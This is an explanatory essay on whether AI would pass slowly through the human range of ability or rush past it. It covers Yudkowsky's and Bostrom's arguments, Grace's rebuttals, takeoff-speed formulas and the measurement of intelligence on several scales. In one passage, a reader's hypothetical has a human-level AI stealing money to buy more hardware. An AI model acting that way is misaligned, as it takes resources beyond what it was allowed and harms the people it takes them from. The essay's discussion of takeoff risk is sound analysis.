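# Would AI pass slowly through the range of human ability or rush past it?

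## Where the claim comes from and what its terms mean

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how quickly AI will pass through the range of human ability. One side holds that this range is narrow on a scale that includes animals and possible machines, so an AI that has taken decades to match the least intelligent human will surpass the most intelligent very soon afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, popularized this view.

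The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the claim with invented dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Someone who saw AI reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might expect it to reach the average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, there is no basis for expecting the last step to take ten years, and AI might equal the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

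The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that people argue over the width of the human range because it determines how much time would pass between AI capable enough to matter to the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence. A long gap would let people see powerful AI coming and prepare for it, while a short one might not.

### The village idiot and Einstein

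Yudkowsky set out the picture in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), using a drawing from his lectures on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to design better machines could set off runaway growth in ability. He begins with the everyday scale of intelligence, a horizontal line with "village idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. He calls this scale parochial because people deal socially only with other people, so the only minds they meet fall between those two labels.

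On his own line, the mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are all crowded near the left end, and the line continues far to the right of Einstein. The distance between the village idiot and Einstein, which filled the everyday line, is only a small gap on his.

Yudkowsky argues from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky likens to engine tweaks, but all humans share one brain design. Within the space of possible designs, any two humans are very close together, and a chimpanzee is much further away. Yudkowsky adds that a chimp could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

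Yudkowsky takes his examples for the long stretch to the right of Einstein from science fiction. He would put a "Jupiter Brain" there, a computer the size of a planet, or Deep Thought, the machine in Douglas Adams's novels that started from "I think therefore I am" and deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone managed to shut it off. He admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy, and claims only that reading science fiction helps people imagine minds outside their own era. He also argues that the human brain is badly suited to research, and compares doing physics with it to building the fastest car ever made entirely of Jello. In his account, evolution fitted people to hunt deer and argue over who gets the meat, and even with trillions of synapses they must concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

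Yudkowsky's essay is about whom a thinker should take as a model (he chose an imagined AI over Einstein). His line shows where minds stand, but he gives no dates or rate of progress for AI moving along it. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* spells out the further inference that if the distance from village idiot to Einstein is small, then the development effort needed to cover it (the research, computing power and time) is small too, and progress that seemed slow before will look very fast around the human level.

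### Hofstadter's objection

Yudkowsky reports that Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Hofstadter said it seemed wrong to put the village idiot next to Einstein: "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless, especially because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had learned of the idea of a Jupiter Brain when he was twelve, and it had never occurred to him that anyone would look for a human physicist at that end of the scale.

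Yudkowsky records no reasons for Hofstadter's view. Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, tried to supply some in the comment thread *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* Perhaps he thought the gap between Einstein and the village idiot was larger than the gap between the village idiot and a chimp, since chimps can be pretty clever. Or perhaps he was only reading the drawing by the usual convention. When a solid line turns into dots, most people assume the last solid point marks the furthest thing known to exist, which among minds would be Einstein's.

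The essay has a third line, based on an observation by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Some academics who discuss transhumanism, the idea that technology could carry people beyond present human limits, seem to picture mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein as evenly spaced. They grant that minds exist below the human range and could exist outside it, but they make the step from average human to professor as large as the step from mouse to chimp. Four of the six gaps on their line lie between the village idiot and Einstein, so an AI that moved from mouse to Einstein at a steady pace would spend two-thirds of the time inside the human range.

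### Bostrom's train

The expectation that machines would not stop at human ability is older than either writer. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's drawing adds a different consideration, how little humans differ from one another in intelligence.

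Both ideas appear in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership. Bostrom compares AI research to a railway journey. However many stops away human-level AI is, the next station, superhuman intelligence, is only a short distance beyond it, and the train "might not pause or even decelerate" at Humanville, the human-level station. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, points out that later in the book Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence.

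A year after the book came out, Bostrom gave the same picture to a general audience in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). He says most people imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or Ed Witten, a leading string theorist, at the other. He thinks the scale probably looks different from the point of view of AI. In his account, AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, meaning it can find its way through cluttered surroundings as well as a mouse can. It takes many more years and a great deal of investment to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and still more years to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later", it is beyond Witten. Bostrom says, "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station. It's likely, rather, to swoosh right by."

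Bostrom makes a slightly stronger claim in the talk than in the book, where he writes only that the train "might" not pause. The train also covers a different range of ability in each. In the book it travels from human-level AI to superhuman AI, and in the talk from the least able human to a point past one of the most able. Bostrom does not say in the talk how long a "moment" is.

Bostrom does offer an argument of his own, based on apes. He shows a picture of Witten beside one of Kanzi, a bonobo that had learned 200 word-symbols. He says their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is somewhat larger and perhaps has a few tricks in its wiring. The differences cannot be very complicated, he argues, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. He concludes that relatively minor changes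 led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that a further change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences. Bostrom also uses physics where Yudkowsky used fictional computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but can approach the speed of light in computers. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

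Specialists at the time mostly expected a slower transition. Bostrom reports surveys in which the respondents, taken together, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. One group gave only 5% and 50%. Bostrom cautions that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and he thought an early arrival more likely than the respondents did.

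### Range, level, crossing time and takeoff

The human range is the span of ability from the weakest to the strongest human performers, on one task or in general. For chess, AI Impacts conservatively puts it at about 800 (a beginner) to 2800 (a world champion) on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The top of a range is usually easy to find, but the bottom is a matter of choice. A person in a coma fails at nearly every task, so a range that included everyone would start at zero. A beginner who knows the rules is a more useful starting point.

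"Human level" is a looser phrase for performance somewhere within that range, and it means little until one knows which humans it refers to. The surveys in Bostrom's book define human-level machine intelligence as matching a typical person in most professions, and his talk defines it as doing almost any job at least as well as an adult. Both definitions use an ordinary competent adult as the standard, so an AI that met either one would already have passed the village idiot. When the phrase refers to general ability, it is also hard to apply because there is no settled way to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

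Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top. It depends on the ability and on the two points chosen as the bottom and top. Bostrom's "few moments" is a crossing time for general intelligence, from the village idiot to Ed Witten. The crossing time for chess from beginner to champion is a separate measure, as is the one from club player to champion.

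Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. In Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 6*, written for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarizes Bostrom's three speeds:

| Takeoff | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days |
| Moderate | months to years |
| Slow | decades or centuries |

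Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord define these speeds differently in an analysis for the Future of Humanity Institute, where a fast takeoff may last months and a slow one only years. A three-year transition is therefore slow by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

Bostrom analyses the speed with a simple ratio:

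rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

Takeoff and crossing time overlap but differ. A crossing runs from the weakest humans to the strongest, while a takeoff begins at some version of human level and ends far above everybody. An example of a moderate takeoff in Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how much the two can differ. In it, AI displays some vaguely human-like abilities, at the level of a young child, by 2047. It is still less intelligent than a smart adult late in 2065, and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. AI therefore spends about eighteen years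 between the young child and the smart adult, then goes from below the smart adult to far beyond Einstein in about one year.

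## The argument from a narrow human range to a sudden passage

Yudkowsky's line and Bostrom's train both show AI going straight through a short human range, but leave out the assumptions behind this picture. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, spelled out the reasoning before arguing against it. In her version, AI development will probably cross the human range "in a blink" because human brains are so similar to one another. AI would become superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human, without spending years employable but limited, or good at its job but not good enough for promotion.

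Grace thinks this reasoning is wrong. To see where it might fail, it helps to separate the steps that her paragraph runs together:

1. The human range is narrow on some scale of intelligence, compared with the distance AI must cover to reach it.
2. Distance on that scale tracks development effort, so a short distance takes little research, computing power and time.
3. Progress does not slow down inside the range.
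4. There is much room above the range.
5. Nobody halts development there.

If all five hold, AI crosses the human range quickly and keeps going. The claim about warning needs one more premise:

6. People take AI seriously only once it comes near the human range.

### What depends on each premise

The argument needs the human range to be narrow (1), because otherwise there is no reason to expect AI to cross it faster than it passed through earlier stages. But a narrow range does not by itself predict how much research crossing it will take. Yudkowsky's evidence for a narrow range is that all human brains share one design, and brains with similar designs may not take similar effort to build. AI Impacts therefore treats performance and development effort as separate measures. Grace disputes the argument at this step (2), suggesting that the smartest people may be better-made copies of the common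 design. If so, their existence is little evidence of how hard it is to design something smarter.

If intelligence is measured in units of development effort, effort tracks distance by definition. But then the range is no longer obviously narrow, because similar anatomy does not show that the effort needed to cross it is small. Using anatomy to establish the first premise and development effort to establish the second means changing scales partway through the argument.

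The best defence of the link between distance and effort comes from evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines that engineers take eighty years to build AI at the level of Homo erectus, an extinct relative of modern humans. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety years to reach Homo sapiens, because evolution took far longer to produce Homo erectus than to get from there to us. He admits that the early steps might be much easier for engineers than for evolution, and the last step only slightly easier, so that each took eighty years. He thinks this improbable, since nothing we have observed suggests such an irregularity. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake, because whoever can build Homo erectus can already build the cortex, the cerebellum and most of the rest.

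Yudkowsky partly acknowledges a gap in that defence. If someone from the future told him that the second stage had taken as long as the first, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of Homo erectus without building anything like its brain. Chess programs had already beaten people by methods that did not carry over to other abilities. His comparison also covers only the approach to the human range, from an ancestor to modern humans. It gives no evolutionary time for the step from the village idiot to Einstein, because they belong to the same species.

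The case for steady progress inside the range (3) is that nobody has found a reason to expect otherwise. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why building intelligence should become sharply harder just past human equivalence. The essay *How Smart Are Humans?* reports the same idea as part of a common argument that AI will soon far outstrip people, then sets out to describe a realistic scenario in which it would not. One good reason to expect a slowdown near human level would overturn this premise, even if the range were narrow.

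If there were no room above the human range (4), AI could cross it quickly and then stop at the top. *How Smart Are Humans?* gives the common argument that people are so much smarter than animals that the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if humans were at the very top. Yudkowsky adds that people play chess with visual systems that evolved to pick out tigers, and invent computer science with brains mostly adapted to outwitting one another. He infers that a mind designed for such work could do it much better.

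The prediction of a short crossing depends on what people choose to do. Yudkowsky assumes for his analysis that no one deliberately impedes the AI's growth, and Bostrom attaches a similar condition when he predicts that the effort going into AI will increase during the transition. Neither argues that people would be unable to halt development (5).

The last premise (6) is about the observers. People could still have decades of warning before a short crossing if they treated a machine with a mouse's abilities, and later one with a chimpanzee's, as signs of what was coming. Yudkowsky thinks most would not. They are used to a scale of intelligence that starts at the village idiot, so AI climbing steadily from lizard to mouse appears stuck at the bottom. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates the danger of waiting with a colony of 100 people on Mars that doubles every twenty years, on a planet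 able to support 10 billion. If the colonists start worrying about overpopulation only when the planet is three-quarters full, they will start after about five centuries, with roughly eight years left before it is full (Alexander says six).

How much this matters also depends on how fast AI crosses the human range. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that a gradual takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. Even people who started late could use that time.

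### One rate of progress, two sets of dates

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander shows how much the width of the human range matters, with AI improving at the same rate in each case. He invents an extended IQ scale, warning that real IQ does not work this way, and supposes that AI gains two points a year from 2020. He spreads human scores widely to illustrate a slow takeoff, then bunches them together, as he thinks evolution and neuroscience suggest, to illustrate a moderate one.

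| AI reaches the level of | Score, wide range | Year | Score, narrow range | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| a chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| the village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| an average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

(At two points a year, the first step on the wide scale should take ten years rather than fifteen. The slip does not affect the intervals after it.)

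AI takes seventy years to go from village idiot to Einstein if the human range is wide, and five if it is narrow. If the range is wide, people see the trend long before 2050, and for fifty years after 2070 some of them are still smarter than the machines. Alexander imagines them working with AIs as equals, testing and retesting the AIs' programming, and building institutions for cooperation. If the range is narrow, AI goes from the average human to Einstein in one year. Five years later, it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot.

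Alexander's FAQ bases the narrow scale on evolution. Rat-like creatures took about fifty million years to become chimpanzees, and chimpanzees took about five million to become humans. The step from an average human to Einstein took only ordinary variation, with no further evolution. But his scores do not strictly follow these figures. If research time were proportional to evolutionary time, and the step from rat to chimpanzee took fifteen years, the step from chimpanzee to human would take eighteen months, yet he allows fifteen years just to reach the village idiot. His scale is therefore a compromise between evolutionary time and some other sense of how far apart these minds are.

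Even his narrow range takes five years to cross. For AI to cross the human range in a few moments, as Bostrom described in his talk, the range would have to be far narrower or progress within it much faster.

### A formula for the crossing time

Bostrom's ratio makes it possible to treat width and speed together. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it in the notation of calculus:

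dI/dt = O/R

I is intelligence, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Benthall objects that Bostrom gives no units for any of them, and Bostrom himself calls the expression only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. The expression can still show how the premises fit together.

If intelligence grows at O/R units a year, each unit takes R/O years. A small step dI takes (R/O) × dI years, and the crossing time T is the sum of all such steps from the bottom of the human range to the top:

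T = ∫ (R/O) dI, from the weakest human performers to the strongest

When R and O are constant throughout the range, the sum is the width of the range multiplied by R/O. A narrow range (premise 1) keeps the sum small because there are few steps to add. Distance is exactly proportional to effort (premise 2) when recalcitrance is the same everywhere on the scale. Since that can only be roughly true, premise 3 rules out a local rise in recalcitrance, or a fall in effort, within the human range.

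Suppose AI took 57 years to climb the 19 units to the bottom of the human range, and the range itself is 1 unit wide. Each unit so far has taken an average of 3 years. The table shows how long AI would take to cross the range under different assumptions about what happens next.

| Width of human range | Recalcitrance inside it | Optimization power inside it | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | unchanged | unchanged | 3 years |
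| 1 unit | 10 times higher | unchanged | 30 years |
| 1 unit | unchanged | 10 times higher | about 4 months |
| 10 units | unchanged | 100 times higher | about 4 months |

A narrow human range does not guarantee a short crossing. AI can take anything from a few months to a generation to cross a range covering a twentieth of the scale up to the best humans. It can also cross a range ten times as wide in four months if effort rises enough, so a short crossing does not depend on the range being narrow.

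The arithmetic also shows that crossing the human range in "moments" rather than "soon" requires either much faster progress or a much narrower range. Bostrom's book quotes an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky imagines AI crossing from "infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in a month or some similarly short period. In the example, crossing the 1-unit range in a month requires progress 36 times faster than before, crossing it in a day about 1,100 times faster, and crossing it in five minutes more than 300,000 times faster. If the rate never changed, a one-month crossing after 57 years would need a human range 684 times shorter than the distance already covered, and Yudkowsky's anatomical comparison is far too rough to support a figure like that.

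Beside his version of the drawing, Bostrom makes the more cautious claim that it will almost certainly take longer to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to improve that machine until it is much smarter than any human. In the example, this would be true if the improvement took less than 57 years. AI could even take thirty years to go from the village idiot to Einstein, provided it then took less than 27 years to become much smarter than Einstein.

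### Whether improvement gets easier near human level

A very short crossing thus needs recalcitrance to fall or optimization power to rise, and Bostrom thinks that both may happen. He bases his case for low recalcitrance on a machine's algorithms, its hardware and the knowledge stored in it, which he calls content. This case applies to AI that already matches a representative adult with access to modern sources of information. Even if he is right, these factors would speed up progress only through the upper part of the human range and beyond it. They would not shorten the time AI takes to get from the village idiot to that adult.

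Bostrom suggests that one key algorithmic insight might elude researchers for a long time while they solve every other problem. When they found it, AI could leap from below human level to far above it, skipping the levels between. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this assumption grossly implausible, given sixty years of slow but steady progress and the many parts that make up human intelligence. Grace, answering a reader of her essay, said she knew of very few fields in which one big insight had produced sharp progress. She was looking for jumps worth at least fifteen years of ordinary progress, and knew of about five. That makes the leap Bostrom describes possible but rare, and gives no particular reason to expect it in AI.

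He also imagines a system that combines specialized techniques with a general reasoner. The general reasoner improves quickly, but its answers are worse than the specialized ones, so the system as a whole seems to stand still. Once the general reasoner's answers become better, the whole system suddenly starts to improve just as quickly. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objects that this shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, not why recalcitrance would be low. The general reasoner was easy to improve all along. The change would still surprise people watching from outside.

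Bostrom's most vivid example is an AI that gains ability by reading. He imagines a distant descendant of TextRunner, a research program at the University of Washington that extracted information from 500 million web pages. The descendant reads as fast as TextRunner but understands as much as a ten-year-old. It thinks faster than an adult and remembers more, but knows much less, so its overall ability might be roughly equal to a human's. Within a few weeks it has read and mastered the Library of Congress, and is now at least weakly superintelligent. Bostrom calls such a stock of ready-made material a "content overhang".

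The hardware argument is similar. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, its owners could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Custom chips might multiply that by another 10 to 100. So when the software was ready, the world might already have the hardware to run vast numbers of copies at great speed.

Grace replies, in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, that developers would already have used these easy gains. She asks why a machine that reads extremely fast would reach human level without having read most of the internet earlier, when it was less intelligent and still learning to read. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, a project would probably have bought plenty of it. These sources of progress would be enormous if AI first appeared at human level with none of them used, but she expects researchers to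 get there by exploiting every source of improvement they can find, including these, which do not seem to require human-level intelligence. In terms of the formula, the overhangs would then lower recalcitrance while AI was still below the human range, and would be used up before it entered that range.

Other readers in that discussion tried to answer her point. One suggested that machines below human level might not be able to read properly at all, so the library becomes useful to them only once they reach that level. The same reader added that one must then explain why the ability to read arrives so abruptly. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would make a large difference to a few people in a basement, but much less to a government project that already had all the computers it could use.

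Grace's argument seems stronger than Bostrom's on content and hardware, though Bostrom allowed for part of it. He notes that the first machine to match an adult might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. This is one reason he cannot rule out a slow takeoff. Developers later built language models in the order Grace expected, training them on a large part of the public web while their general ability was still far below an adult's.

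### Rising effort and self-improving AI

Bostrom expects the remaining factor, optimization power, to rise in two phases, the first of which depends on people. As a system nears or passes the level of an ordinary adult, its promise attracts money, researchers and computing power, especially if its success is unexpected.

More effort does not always bring faster progress, however. *Superintelligence 6* examines renewable energy, a case Grace chose before she knew how it would turn out. Government research funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technological progress, some of which followed an almost straight line. She did not investigate why. One example cannot settle what would happen in AI, but it shows that a tenfold increase in spending is not the same as a tenfold increase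 in optimization power.

In Bostrom's second phase, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. This phase begins at what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own efforts contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's combined. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the repeated process of improvement, whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does most of it.

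He gives a simple model of what might follow. Before the crossover, outsiders supply a constant effort c, and recalcitrance falls as the system improves (R = 1/I), so that

dI/dt = c × I

which he sets to double the system's capacity every eighteen months. At the crossover the system's own effort, which he takes to equal its intelligence I, has grown as large as c. Adding the two gives

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

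The next doubling takes seven and a half months instead of eighteen. Capacity is a thousand times higher just before eighteen months, when the equation gives an infinite value, so growth must hit physical limits before then. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration.

These equations don't include the width of the human range. Suppose the range is wide, with the strongest person a hundred times as capable as the weakest on this scale. With outside effort alone, AI would take about ten years to cross it. If the crossover came at the bottom of the range, AI would take less than eighteen months. A person can therefore reject Yudkowsky's drawing and still expect a fast takeoff. Someone who accepts the drawing could also expect the crossing to take several years, because they think AI will contribute little to its own improvement.

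Alexander also keeps the two arguments separate. The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the bunched-up scale to argue for a moderate takeoff, and hardware and self-improvement to argue for a fast one. In his example, an AI as smart as Einstein makes forty breakthroughs a year in AI research, or one every nine days, and each cuts the wait for the next by about a tenth. The waiting times (9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on) never add up to more than 90 days, so an AI that started on 1 January is making a breakthrough every second by the end of March. The AI starts at the top of the human range, so the width of that range doesn't affect the result.

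The self-improvement argument has its own weak point in recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. Benthall assumes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as it might if the system made the easy discoveries first and had to search longer for each later one. The extra effort from a smarter system then cancels out the extra difficulty of improving it, and growth settles towards a constant rate instead of exploding. Bostrom does discuss diminishing returns, although Benthall says he does not mention this possibility. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could still happen if recalcitrance rose only moderately while effort grew quickly enough. Benthall's model shows how much that argument depends on how fast recalcitrance rises, but he does not present the model as decisive.

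Self-improvement speeds AI's passage through the human range only if it becomes strong before AI reaches the top of that range. Yudkowsky thinks it could begin well below Good's starting point, a machine that far surpasses every human. An AI with the general intelligence of Homo erectus but outsized skill at programming might be enough. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example that makes strong self-improvement look more distant. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. A tool has to do a large part of its makers' work before improving it greatly speeds up further improvements.

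The distinction affects how much we can learn from past crossings. In the *Falling Einstein* essay, written a year after the FAQ, Alexander found Grace's evidence of decades-long crossings "overall very convincing" and asked how to reconcile it with the force of Yudkowsky's argument. A slow crossing at ordinary rates of effort is evidence that the range is wide, that distance does not track effort, or that progress slows inside the range. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement. AI Impacts acknowledges that, because people did the work in the earlier cases, the time scale might be much shorter if future progress came from AI improving itself.

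## What a scale of intelligence measures

Calling the range of human ability "narrow" has no meaning until someone names the scale. Two people can disagree about how far apart Einstein and the village idiot are even if they agree on every fact about both. Writers on this subject have used at least four scales, often without saying which.

### Four scales

One scale is brain design, meaning how differently two minds are built. Yudkowsky's anatomical comparison of Einstein and the village idiot belongs here.

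A second scale measures the distance between two levels of ability by the development effort needed to get from one to the other. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends directly on that effort, but engineers learn how much is needed only by doing the work.

A test score is the number of correct answers to a fixed set of questions. Scores are easy to collect from people and language models but hard to collect from mice. They also depend on who chose the questions.

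The last scale is results achieved in the world, such as games won, theorems proved or money earned.

The range of human ability can be narrow when measured by brain design but wide when measured by results. Two people with the same brain anatomy might each attempt a fifty-step proof in which a single mistake ruins everything. If one gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 90%, the first is only 1.1 times as reliable on any one step, but nearly 120 times as likely to complete the whole proof correctly (61% versus 0.5%).

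The choice of task matters just as much. If the task is to discover special relativity, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and almost everybody else score zero, and Einstein is far to the right, where Hofstadter thought he belonged. If the task is to hold a conversation, nearly all adults succeed and no chimp does, so people bunch together as they do in Yudkowsky's drawing. The differences between people therefore look much larger on tasks hard enough to make someone famous than on tasks that almost everyone can do but other animals can't.

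| Scale | Human range | Where a chimpanzee falls | Where an AI falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain design | narrow | well outside the human range | nowhere, unless it copies a brain |
| Development effort | unknown in advance | unknown in advance | known once someone has built it |
| Test scores | depends on the questions | cannot take most human tests | anywhere, test by test |
| Results in the world | wide on hard tasks, narrow on easy ones | near zero on most human tasks | anywhere, task by task |

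The range of human ability is most clearly narrow when measured by brain design, but AI does not improve by moving along that scale. Chess programs went from losing to beginners to beating champions without ever resembling a beginner's or a champion's brain in design.

### Ranks and distances

Even on a single scale, ranking minds is easier than measuring the distances between them. The finishing order of a race ranks the runners but doesn't show whether the winner led by a second or an hour. The Celsius scale has equal intervals, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is only the freezing point of water. Length has both equal intervals and a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

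Yudkowsky's line needs a scale with at least equal intervals, because its point is that one gap is small and another large. If people know only the ranks, they can stretch or squeeze any part of the line without contradicting anything they know. For example, Shulman's academics space mouse, chimp, village idiot, professor and Einstein evenly, but the order is the same as on Yudkowsky's line.

IQ scores are based on rank, so they don't measure the distance between people's abilities. Test makers rank a large sample of people by their number of correct answers, then assign scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. A score of 115 means doing better than about 84% of people, and 130 better than about 98%. Suppose people with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 answer 30, 40 and 44 questions correctly on some test. The first 15 IQ points correspond to ten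 more correct answers, and the next 15 to only four. If the test makers added more hard questions, the second gap might become larger than the first, though everyone could keep the same IQ.

IQ scores rank people against other people, so the scale does not extend below the lowest-scoring person or above the highest, and a chimpanzee has no IQ. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so no sample could show how someone with that score would perform. Alexander therefore has good reason to warn that real IQ does not work like his extended scale, which puts a rat at 10 and Einstein at 200.

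Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this makes them generally as intelligent as people. Skill at such puzzles may correlate with wider abilities, but at best only among humans. A machine's score gives its rank among human test-takers on those puzzles. Once it answers every question correctly, the test cannot measure further improvement.

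### A mouse, a chimpanzee and a human

To compare species, researchers need something that all of them have, and the usual candidate is the brain. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain weight divided by the brain weight expected for a mammal of its size. Cairó (2017), in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, gives the formula that the researcher Harry Jerison developed in the late 1960s, with both weights in grams:

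EQ = brain weight ÷ (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

An average mammal has an EQ of 1. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* lists a chimpanzee with a 46-kilogram body and a 382-gram brain. The formula predicts a brain of about 154 grams for that body, so the chimpanzee's EQ is 2.48. The same paper gives humans an EQ of 6.62, while *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* gives 7.3 to 7.7 for humans and 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees. Round figures of 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human are close enough to show the problem.

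| Step | By subtraction | By division |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2 | 5 times |
| Chimpanzee to human | 5 | 3 times |

The gap between chimpanzee and human is larger than the gap between mouse and chimpanzee when measured by subtraction, but smaller when measured by division. Suppose AI took 70 years to go from mouse to human at a steady pace. If its level rose by the same amount every year, it would reach the chimpanzee after 20 years and need another 50 to reach the human. If its level grew by the same factor every year, it would reach the chimpanzee after about 42 years and need only 28 more. Both calculations use the same brain weights, so the weights can't show which kind of step is right.

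EQ is also a poor guide to intelligence. Cairó gives one species of dolphin an EQ of 5.55, more than twice the chimpanzee's. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites capuchin monkeys and gorillas as a pair whose EQs do not match their cognitive abilities. Simpler measures do worse. Elephants and sperm whales have much heavier brains than people, and a shrew's brain makes up 10% of its body weight, compared with less than 2% for a human.

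Among people, brain size is an even weaker measure of intelligence. According to Cairó, most studies find a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between brain volume and IQ, and a review of 88 studies found only 0.24. Squaring these correlations shows that brain volume accounts for roughly 6% to 16% of the variation in IQ. Einstein's cranial capacity was 1,230 cubic centimetres, well below the adult average, so a scale based on brain size would place him below the ordinary person.

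### What a chess rating measures

Chess offers a much better scale, though for only one ability. The Elo system turns a difference in rating into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In Pohl's (2026) tests of chess programs, Stockfish 16 is rated 94 points below Stockfish 19, so the formula gives it an expected score of 37% against the newer version. It scored 36.9% over 3,000 games, most of them draws.

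A given lead in Elo rating means the same odds anywhere on the scale, so the scale has equal intervals. But it has no natural zero, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A champion at 2800 is therefore not three and a half times as good as a beginner at 800.

Magnus Carlsen led the human chess rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). AI Impacts puts a beginner at 800, so the human range is about 2,000 points wide. Pohl puts the best engine, Stockfish 19, at 3905, about 1,100 points above Carlsen. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is nearly twice the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish.

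Distances on a line must add up, and rating points do, but odds multiply along a chain of players. When one player has odds of 10 to 1 against a second, who has odds of 10 to 1 against a third, the formula gives the first player odds of 100 to 1 against the third. Comparing the distances in odds would therefore be misleading. A lead of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to 1, and a lead of 1,100 points means odds of about 560 to 1, so the human range would look 180 times as wide as the gap above it.

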